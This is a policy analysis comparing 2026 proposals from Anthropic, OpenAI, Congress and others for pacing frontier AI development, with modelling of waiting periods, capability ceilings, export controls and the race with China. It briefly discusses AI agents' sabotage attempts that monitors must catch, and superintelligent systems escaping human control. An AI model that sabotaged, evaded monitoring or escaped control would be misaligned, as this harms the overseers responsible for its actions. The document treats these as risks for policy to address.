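If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, a 90-day wait delays the next model by 30 days. If it would make research three times as fast, the delay is 60 days. The rule therefore causes little delay when models improve slowly and more when each generation speeds up the next, as a control rod should. But it can never delay a model by more than the waiting period, however fast AI research becomes. A lab that once took a year per generation and now takes three months would take at most six months with a 90-day wait.

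A lab could also get around the words "significantly more capable" by releasing a series of small improvements to its own staff, none large enough to trigger the wait. The exception for safety work is another weak point, because the same model might write both software that monitors AI agents and software that trains them. Embedded evaluators could check this, but only if they have enough access. Thezvi writes that the labs promised evaluators full employee-like access but aren't yet giving it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

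### Blocking models that outrun their safeguards

Amodei's November outline proposes two separate blocking powers. The principle on testing would let the government stop a release, a training run or internal use if it found an unacceptable risk, following a defined administrative process. The principle on pacing would have an agency set capability levels in advance, and the safety and security measures required at each. The agency could then block any model that reached a level without the required measures.

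For example, the agency might decide that a model able to run a month-long hacking campaign by itself needs monitoring that catches at least 99 percent of sabotage attempts. If a lab's monitoring caught only 90 percent, the lab would have to stop until it improved. These numbers are made up. Nobody would need to predict an attack or estimate the damage. Under the October draft, the same lab could continue unless an evaluator and then a judge concluded that a disaster was imminent.

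If nobody can tell how dangerous a model is, the October draft lets the company go ahead, while the pacing rule could hold it back until it had demonstrated adequate safeguards. The pacing rule is more useful for restraining a race, because rivals would face the same demand before anyone had proof of danger. It is also riskier for companies, because an agency that required too much monitoring could stop the whole industry over a standard that nobody can meet. If the agency required too little, it would approve unsafe models. Thezvi's complaint about the testing principle also applies here. He notes that the major labs already test their models before release, so the question is what happens when a model does badly.

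It is hard to say how much the law would slow developers down until the agency chooses its thresholds, and a company that supports the principle could still oppose every threshold.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei published his outline, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a system that shares people's intentions could escape human control if it became far more capable than anything people could understand. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would be part of shared safety standards and could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before its models passed each set level. For the first level, OpenAI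 would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

OpenAI's proposal resembles Amodei's pacing rule, and OpenAI similarly argued that shared standards would keep the more careful companies from falling behind. But Amodei wants an agency to enforce his rule, while OpenAI did not specify who would enforce its proposal.

OpenAI did suggest a measure of capability. It would combine other evaluations with *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text:

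perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and improves fairly steadily as models grow, but it would be awkward as a legal limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the values are hard to compare between labs, partly because labs split text into tokens differently. Suppose one lab's model predicts a passage of 100 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Another lab's model predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 50 longer tokens. It gives each token a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. A law could fix this by measuring prediction per character.

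Pachocki's other, more serious concession is that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore make a model much more capable without approaching the limit. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal would have to rely heavily on the other evaluations, which have the testing difficulties that Anthropic and Meta have both complained about.

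### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Companies covered | What it limits | Who decides | Power to block training? | State law and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's framework, June** | Those with models above 10^25 FLOP and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Release of models with unacceptable risks in four areas | The government, after outside tests | No | States keep full authority unless a strong federal law exists |
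| **OpenAI's Blueprint and September post** | The handful of labs with the most capable models | Release before a CAISI evaluation or deadline | The developer | No | States act until Congress does |
| **Amodei, September** | Frontier companies | The pace of progress, through coordination | Companies, with government support | No | Nothing in the three steps |
| **Anthropic's draft bill, October** | Frontier developers; reportedly models above 10^25 FLOP | Release or use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Unclear | Overrides some state rules |
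| **Amodei, 30 November** | Companies at or near the frontier | Release, training and internal use, plus a wait of 60 to 90 days | An agency such as CAISI | Yes | States may go further in most areas; liability stays |
| **Altman and Brockman, 30 November** | Those whose models pass a set level | How far AI exceeds human abilities | Left open | Left open | Left open |

Anthropic described the October bill as putting its June framework into practice. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, accepts that description but cautions that the bill is an early, private draft. The bill is compatible with the June request to block "unacceptable" risks because that request didn't define "unacceptable". But a member of Congress who had read only the June essay would probably have expected a stronger bill.

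### Did Anthropic change its position on state law?

In June Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", which left open what should happen if Congress passed one. The October draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and the reporting of critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Those subjects make up most of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, and include the annual audit that Illinois added three months earlier.

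In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. "Primarily" and "most" allow for exceptions, but if those were disclosure, audits and incident reports, states would be free to go further mainly in areas where they have done little so far. On any natural reading, Anthropic's position changed between October and November.

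The midterm elections took place between the two proposals. Parekh describes the result as a "blue wave" and links it to Amodei's preference for a floor. Democrats have mostly resisted attempts to weaken the safeguards in California, Illinois and New York, so Anthropic had a practical reason to drop the October clause. Amodei had also fought a proposed freeze on state AI laws in 2025, so the November proposal is closer to his earlier position than the October draft was. He may have overruled his lobbyists, or he may have adjusted the proposal to what the new Congress would support.

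He was clearer on liability, saying that obeying a federal AI law should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care and harms someone, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Anthropic had relied much more on liability in 2024, when it asked California to remove most penalties that applied before any harm occurred.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers asked for less. Common Dreams notes that Amodei's November plan is more detailed and has more explicit limits than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" in September. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in three words, without outlining a policy. Neither statement commits a company to supporting a bill.

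Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an international regulatory body in the summer, according to Swanson in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment*. Swanson regards such ideas as a threat to American investment. Sacks blamed Hassabis and one other executive for the proposed industry body modelled on FINRA.

FINRA writes rules for its member stockbrokers, inspects them, fines them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and has to approve most of its rules. An AI version could hire engineers at industry salaries and update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. But FINRA can discipline brokers only because those who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. If a lab could leave the AI body and keep training models, expulsion would do little more than embarrass it, and membership would be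 another voluntary commitment. If the law made membership compulsory, Sacks would have a point when he says the body would work like a government regulator, but having that power over labs would also be the reason to create it.

Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an open letter in the summer that urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, and Google added its name soon afterwards. The signatories also asked officials not to confuse *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, with unlawfully copying models. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only major frontier lab that neither signed the letter nor publicly supported it. Lehane repeated the request not to restrict open models in September, in the same post where he called for mandatory safety rules. A law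 could satisfy both requests if it applied only to frontier models and most open models remained less advanced than those.

### Trump's refusal and the White House Accord

President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to Infostart, he opposes limits partly because he thinks they would hold American companies back against their Chinese rivals and believes existing law enforcement and the courts offer enough protection. The courts can punish a hacker or award damages, but they have no general power to stop a company from training a dangerous model. In June, his administration used export controls rather than the courts to force Anthropic's models offline.

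On 29 September Trump invited the heads of several technology companies to the White House. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended, and Brockman represented OpenAI. The meeting produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which the companies police themselves. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei wrote in November that the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

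A public promise to the president may be harder to drop than a company policy, and an auditor who finds a problem could embarrass the company into fixing it. But the Accord has no legal penalty, so E stays at zero in the two-lab game. A company that signed it could also tell Congress that a law is no longer necessary, though Amodei didn't. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that two months after the meeting he was still asking for legislation and arguing that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

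### Congress and the case for a ban

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, but its members had put forward several proposals. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Over the summer, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. That goes further than OpenAI's Blueprint but not as far as the power over training that Amodei proposed. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Cruz had invited Altman to condemn prior approval in 2025, so his role in the bill suggests that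 the politics had changed at least a little.

Sanders and Casar think these proposals don't address the main problem. When Amodei published his November outline, Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and that he and Sanders had a bill to do it. A waiting period doesn't answer this objection. If nobody knows how to control a system far more intelligent than people, building it three months later is no safer unless someone learns how by then.

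Häggström makes the same argument using the analogy of a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50 km/h, although the driver needed to stop. He raised the figure to 85 after the November essay.

Amodei gave three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are enormous, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi replies that Amodei never explains why he is so confident about safety or how he would find out he was wrong. Thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei rejects a ban only because of China, though his other two reasons suggest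 he would reject one anyway.

The two sides therefore disagree about how useful extra time would be. If Amodei is right that a year or two of research on today's models would greatly reduce the danger, a law that provides that time could be enough. His proposed wait would provide at most 90 days per generation unless the agency extended it, so most of the time would have to come from the power to block. If Sanders and Casar are right that no amount of pacing makes superintelligence acceptable, the five principles would mostly determine when companies build it.

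Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed will lapse when a new one takes over in January 2027, so Trahan and Obernolte would have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again. In any chamber that Democrats control, they will choose the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing. That should help proposals that leave state laws in place and hurt ones like Anthropic's October draft. But Trump will still be president, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

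## Would a national law bind every competitor that matters?

An act of Congress could stop Anthropic from training a model, but not Moonshot AI in China. In the two-lab game, a law could still benefit the labs it covered if a third lab outside it was far enough behind. So whether a national limit can work depends on which labs it leaves out and how close they are to the labs it covers.

### Who would escape

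Foreign developers are the largest gap in a national law, and no 2026 proposal for domestic rules closes it. Parekh notes that Amodei intends his principles for other countries' laws too, but those countries would have to adopt them. Congress could also bar untested foreign models from the American market. In a Guancha interview that Fudan University carries, the interviewer mentions reports that the Trump administration was considering restricting or even banning Chinese models. Moonshot would lose customers under a ban, but it could still train its next model in China.

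A national law would also fail to contain models whose weights are already public. Chinese labs published new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei's blocking power could stop an American developer before it published a model, but no law can recall copies that people have downloaded. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days also would not stop anyone outside the law from using a downloaded model to help build another one the day its weights were published.

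A company just below a threshold could get close to the frontier. Anthropic's June framework would exempt a developer with no more than $500 million a year in AI revenue and $1 billion in AI research spending, even if it exceeded the compute threshold. Suppose a start-up has no revenue and spends $900 million a year. If $1 buys 10^18 FLOP, it could spend $600 million on a single training run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than half of what today's frontier models use, and still be exempt. It could also download a Chinese model and improve it for much less, so the law would have to specify whether the threshold counts computing power that somebody else paid for. OpenAI prefers duties based on capability, which would help, but Lehane wants them to apply only to a handful of "well-resourced" laboratories, so coverage would still depend partly on a company's size.

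A rule that applies at release doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use. OpenAI's proposed CAISI test and the blocking power that Anthropic requested in June both have this gap. Anthropic's October draft appears to cover internal use, but only in an emergency. Amodei's November outline covers both training and internal use. His reason, in Parekh's summary, is that an internal model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one. OpenAI is developing a system to monitor its own internal use and hopes the work will inform federal policy, but monitoring wouldn't let officials stop anything.

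### How far behind is China?

President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules, according to Infocom. The fear is that American labs will slow down, Chinese labs won't, and the dangerous models will come from China instead. This objection is stronger against a law that delays training, but weak against disclosure laws. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes duties such as publishing a safety policy and testing whether a model can hack infrastructure as relatively cheap.

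Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, based its estimate on computing power. The top US labs have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation, in which Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to Epoch's figure. Amodei says US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

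The gap looks much smaller in Stanford University's AI Index. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7 percent, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). Converting that lead into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. If the points work like chess ratings, as they do in some chatbot rankings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Two models could be that close on everyday questions and much further apart at hacking or AI research. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what "leading" means, since a small advantage in models may not outweigh manufacturing, energy and engineering talent.

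People also disagree about whether the gap is growing. In January, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said China had only a slim chance of catching up and blamed US chip controls, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, team member Aqib Zakaria said on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Kimi and Xi* that everyone in the US AI community was now "a little bit afraid". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted China would match Claude Mythos before the end of 2026. Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview in April, so the gap would be less than nine months.

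### Released models and hidden ones

Epoch measures the American lead by public release dates, but Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Some evidence suggests Chinese labs release theirs sooner. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, bringing it to about nine months, but this is one writer's estimate. Freedom Bunker cites anonymous claims, which outsiders can't check, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more capable than anything they have shipped.

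A law can affect these two gaps in opposite ways. If officials delay a release by three months, the public gap may shrink by up to three months, but the lab's best model stays just as good. The hidden gap could grow, because Chinese labs would have to wait longer for a new American model to learn from. ChinaTalk calls this kind of learning *drafting*, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It includes distillation, copying proven techniques, and buying older training data at a discount.

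A limit on training or on AI-assisted research would reduce the hidden lead itself. ChinaTalk expects such a limit to shrink the United States' lead but not eliminate it, since each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power before it. In IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, gives a lead of 13 months, so each doubling is worth roughly three months. American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose one doubling. That is a quarter of the 13 months but half of the 6.5 that remain after distillation, unless the slower pace also leaves Chinese labs with less to copy.

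### Amodei's answer

According to The National, Amodei wants "the best of both worlds", combining domestic regulation with measures to protect the American lead over China. Those measures would be controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese access to remote data centres, better security for weights and algorithmic secrets, and a crackdown on distillation. American labs could then use some of that lead to work on safety.

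The United States has a lot of AI hardware. On ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* in October, co-host Aqib Zakaria estimated that the country had the computing power of more than 30 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, while Chinese-designed chips in China had the equivalent of about one million. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

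Amodei backs three bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would treat advanced chips somewhat like weapons. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes a version of the Act that would give Congress 30 days to review, and possibly block, any licence to export such chips to a foreign adversary. The government would have to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than Nvidia's H200.

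To deal with smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to build security mechanisms into advanced chips and report credible evidence that somebody had diverted or tampered with the chips. The mechanisms might include regular location checks through a server. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions.

The MATCH Act would write existing controls on chipmaking machines into law and press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt equally strict ones within 150 days, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Those controls would include a ban on servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. If the allies refused, the United States could extend its own rules to their companies. China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, in each of 2024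 and 2025. At that rate, it could approach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade.

The bills leave out much of what Amodei asked for. Chinese companies can remotely use almost another million H100-equivalents in data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, nearly as much computing power as China's own chips provide. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate this access. It passed the House, but The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) objects that it is too broad and could burden customers in friendly countries.

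Distillation is harder to stop. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. A lab can hide a model's reasoning but can't easily hide the code the model writes or the actions it takes on a customer's computer.

### Protection for a slower pace, or a limit on rivals?

Export controls could make it safer for American labs to slow down. Anthropic claimed in its May 2026 paper, *2028 AI leadership*, that action against smuggling and distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lab with that lead could go through several long delays without falling behind.

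The same controls would also weaken foreign competitors without requiring anything of Anthropic. Newsmax's *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026) argues that they make scarce chips easier to get, and perhaps cheaper, for a few large American labs. That effect is probably small now because, according to Eastland, Nvidia has told investors not to expect revenue from China. Weaker foreign competition could matter more, because many American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which cost as little as a thirtieth as much to run.

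In a 2025 essay, Amodei denied that export controls were a way to "duck the competition" and said they would keep democracies at the forefront of AI. Anthropic was asking Washington only for transparency rules at home that year, so the controls can't have been meant originally to protect a slower pace of development. By early December 2026, the three bills were close to becoming law, while Amodei's domestic limits were still an outline. If Congress passes the bills and stops there, American labs will have a larger lead and no duty to use it for safety.

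The controls might also backfire. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to restrict satellite exports, after which foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts. He fears the same for chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. However, China wants its own chip industry whatever Congress does, and Huawei's chips are much weaker than American ones. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* warns that Beijing could also retaliate by restricting rare earths.

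A deal with China would cover the competitors that a national law can't. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Such a threat works best if the president can also promise to lift the restrictions. The MATCH Act would stop future presidents from lifting many of the controls on equipment. It would therefore protect the US lead but make Amodei's third step from September, coordination with China, harder to negotiate.

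### Should open-weight models be exempt?

In September, Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models compete on cost, control and response speed, and that some help people defend against hackers. He is right about most open models, because a start-up running a small one on its own servers has little to do with the race to superintelligence.

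But in the same post he predicted that open models would increasingly approach "today's frontier". This is a problem for any law that covers only the most advanced systems at a given time. Suppose a regulator blocks a model in 2026 because it can break into banks. By 2028 an open model with the same ability might be exempt because it is well behind the frontier. A law with a fixed capability threshold would still cover it, and would apply to open and closed models alike.

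Even then, open-weight and closed models would need different treatment. Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator would reasonably want stronger evidence of safety before an open release. American open-weight developers could fairly complain that they had to meet this requirement while Moonshot didn't. But exempting them would weaken any limit on the pace of development, since every lab the law didn't cover could build on what they published.

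### How large a lead does a national limit need?

Suppose American labs are six months ahead and a law delays each new generation by three months. Chinese labs might keep their old pace, or they might slow down too because they have fewer new American models to learn from. If s is the share of each delay that Chinese labs also suffer, then

lead after n generations = 6 − 3 × n × (1 − s)

| Generations under the law | Chinese labs keep their pace (s = 0) | Chinese labs lose half as much time (s = 0.5) |
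|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 0 | 3 months |
| 3 | 3 months behind | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 6 months behind | 0 |

If the law doesn't slow Chinese labs, the lead over them is gone after two generations. If they slow down too because they rely partly on following the leading labs, the lead lasts four. Export controls would extend it further if they also slowed Chinese labs in every generation, and at three months per generation the lead would never shrink.

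Three months is also about the most that Amodei's wait could take off the lead, unless an agency extended the wait. If AI speeds up research so little that the wait takes only one month off the lead per generation, a six-month lead would last six generations. The law would shrink the lead fastest when AI research was accelerating and the extra time was most valuable.

If American labs lost three months on each of Häggström's six generations of recursive self-improvement, they would need an 18-month lead to avoid falling behind, or a nine-month lead if Chinese labs lost half as much time. Eighteen months is within the range that Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in, but it's about two and a half times the gap that Epoch measures.

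## Why do leading and lagging firms take opposite sides?

A rule that shrinks American labs' lead over China can also change which American lab is ahead. Many critics argue that leading firms favour binding rules because the rules preserve their lead, while lagging firms oppose them because they need speed or open models to catch up. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei in September that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race".

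Other critics accuse Anthropic of nearly the reverse. Hot Air reprints two posts from 30 November. One joked that Amodei wanted to slow his competitors enough for Anthropic to stay ahead, and the other said he wanted a law that made them wait for Anthropic to catch up. Anthropic can't be both ahead and behind, and some rules that help a follower hurt the leader, so whether the common claim makes sense depends on how each rule affects the leader's advantage.

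### What each rule does to a six-month lead

Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B, and both improve at the same speed unless a rule delays them. The table shows A's lead after each rule has applied to one generation of models.

| Rule | Effect | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and safety reports | Neither lab delays training | 6 months |
| Three-month wait for every generation at every lab | Both lose three months | 6 months |
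| Three-month wait only for models that advance the frontier | Only A waits | 3 months |
| Capability ceiling that officials lift after four months | A stops while B continues | 2 months |
| Ceiling that a lab may pass once it proves its safeguards work, which takes each lab four months | Both lose four months | 6 months |

Audits and paperwork cost the leading firm relatively little, especially if it is also one of the largest. A delay that applies equally to every firm also leaves the leader the same number of months ahead, though its lead shrinks relative to the time between model generations. If that time grows from six months to nine, a six-month lead falls from a full generation to two-thirds of one.

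A wait that applies only at the frontier is much worse for the leader. Anthropic's voluntary 14 days are of this kind, since they cover each model "that advances the frontier", according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A lab that merely matched its rival's best model wouldn't have to wait under the same rule. At 14 days per generation, A's lead would last about 13 generations. At three months it would last two, and after that whichever lab got ahead would have to wait again. (These are upper bounds, since A could keep using its previous model.)

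Amodei's proposed legal wait would apply to a "significantly more capable" model, but the wording doesn't specify what the model should be compared with. Every lab would have to wait if the comparison were with its own previous model, but only the leading lab would if it were with the best model from any lab.

A capability ceiling stops the leader first. If officials lift it on a fixed date, A loses a month of its lead for every month the ceiling lasts, until B reaches it too. Under Amodei's pacing rule, a lab could instead pass each level by meeting the safety requirements, which favors the lab that meets them fastest. If A needs four months and B needs only one because it copies A's published methods, A's lead falls to three months. If B has neglected safety and needs eight, the lead grows to ten. A leader that trusts its own safety research might therefore benefit from a strict ceiling.

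The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests two other rules that would affect leaders and laggards in less obvious ways. One would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. By then A would probably have released the model, so B could buy access and start using it in research on the same day as A. A would keep its other knowledge but lose the advantage of having better AI models to do its research. It might try to prevent this through its terms of service, since such terms often forbid customers to build competing models.

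The other rule would make companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. A lab with twice the hardware could still do twice as much capability research, but the rule would hurt a lab with large data centres and few customers. If two labs each have 100 units of computing power, the one with customers for 70 units can use all 100 and spend 5 on capability research. The one with customers for only 20 can use about 29 units without breaking the 70 percent rule, which leaves 1.4 for capability research. It would have to cut prices to attract customers or leave most of its chips idle.

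The project prefers a third approach, in which independent assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it. But it warns that officials could use such judgements to punish a company they disliked, which is harder with a rule about shares of computing power. Anthropic has a reason to care about that difference whether it is leading or lagging, because the government forced two of its models offline in June.

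### Models with unequal labs

In one form of self-restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader holds back, while the follower races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the level that current safety knowledge can handle, then pauses until either safety knowledge or the follower catches up. Suppose the leader pauses 2 units above the safe level and 6 units ahead of the follower, which advances by 1 unit a month. If safety knowledge advances by half a unit a month, it catches up with the leader after four months, and by then the leader's lead over the follower has shrunk from 6 units to 2.

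The leader accepts a pause that loses it ground because its own model creates the danger, while the follower's model adds none until it catches up. A law that delayed both firms equally would let the leader take the same pause without losing ground. A leader could support such a law because it fears a disaster, so its support doesn't prove that it only wants to keep its customers.

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues is also useful here, because its teams can know that they are unequal. Precautions slow a team down, so the leader takes only as much care as its advantage allows:

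leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. It wins, so its expected payoff is 0.4, and the laggard gets 0.2 because it values a rival's success half as much as its own. If a law made both take full precautions, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. The leader gains twice as much as the laggard, so it should want the law more. The laggard also gains, so it has no reason to oppose the law. The laggard gets nothing with or without the law only if enmity is total (a value of 1).

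Lagging firms in this model can't catch up, so they don't resist the limits. Real lagging firms hope to catch up, and a rule that fixed every firm's position would end that hope. Their opposition therefore depends on whether they expect to overtake the leader, which an index of today's AI models can't measure.

*To regulate or not* (2019) offers a reason for some laggards to support enforcement. In its model, players either always take precautions or always ignore them, and those who ignore them move faster but risk being caught at each step. A player can therefore fall behind because it is careful, and it would benefit if rivals who ignore precautions were more likely to be caught.

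The other formal work deals less with whether a firm is ahead or behind. Gan models three identical labs. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* has unequal players, but they are an AI model's developer and the specialists who adapt it, which is closer to IBM's dispute with OpenAI in 2023 than to a race between two labs.

Research on other industries mostly compares firms' costs. In *Predation through Regulation* (1987), Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that US workplace-safety and pollution rules could raise some large firms' profits by burdening their smaller competitors more. Amanda Kennard applied the idea of raising rivals' costs to climate regulation in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020). But in AI, a lagging firm can have a cost advantage. Meta has been behind the frontier for much of the period since 2024, yet it can afford compliance better than almost any other developer.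 Its opposition to SB 1047 is therefore hard to explain by the cost of the bill's paperwork alone.

### Do the companies' positions fit?

The ranks for 2024 and 2025 come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The 2026 entries are rougher because they rely on commentators and the companies' own claims. "Fits" means a leader supported a binding rule or a laggard opposed one.

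| Date | Company | Position | Standing | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 | 1st | No |
| Aug 2024 | Google | Opposed SB 1047 | 2nd | No |
| Aug 2024 | xAI (Musk) | Supported SB 1047 | 3rd, close behind Google | No |
| Aug 2024 | Anthropic | Cautiously approved of SB 1047 | 4th | No |
| Aug 2024 | Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | 5th | Yes |
| July 2025 | Meta | Refused to sign the EU Code | Well behind | Yes |
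| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | Sought substitutes for state rules | At or near the top | No |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 | At or near the top | Yes |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Opposed government approval of models | Near the front | No |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Asked for mandatory national rules | Near the front | Yes |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Asked for a legal wait and power to block training | Ahead, in Karpf's view | Yes |
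| Nov 2026 | Google | Made no comparably detailed proposal | First on one coding index, by its own account | No |

The claim that leading firms favor binding limits and lagging firms oppose them fits five of the twelve positions. It does worst on SB 1047, the first real test. OpenAI and Google, the two leading companies, fought the bill, and Musk backed it while xAI trailed them both. Anthropic's fourth place is debatable, because voters on Chatbot Arena reward pleasant answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming. If Anthropic were ranked first, its position would fit the claim, but those of OpenAI and Google still would not.

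Anthropic supported regulation both in 2024, when it ranked fourth, and in 2026, when it was in the lead. OpenAI changed its position even though it was at or near the front on all four of its dates, so its rank can't explain the change.

The claim fits the evidence somewhat better if it distinguishes between types of rule. In June 2026 OpenAI opposed government approval but accepted compulsory tests that couldn't block a release, which is what a leader protecting its schedule would prefer. Anthropic's October draft, with its many reports and narrow blocking power, also looks like a bill written by a leader. Charlie Bullock of LawAI would count that draft, and not the essays, as Anthropic's real position. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that everything in the company's past lobbying fits a wish to race towards recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible.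 That goes too far, given Anthropic's support for the Illinois audits, but the table would look different if it recorded the company's October position instead of its November one.

The November proposal is harder to explain as an attempt to protect a lead. Amodei wrote that US frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a frontier-only wait of 60 to 90 days could erase most of a lead in one generation. Anthropic could still gain if everyone had to wait, or if it expected to meet the safety requirements sooner than its rivals.

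Anthropic's shares rose about 9 percent on the day of the essay, even though it also announced a delay to the company's next model, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. If rules protect the leader, its shares should rise when such rules become more likely. But one essay hardly made the law more likely, and The Straits Times notes that the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so they may have been recovering.

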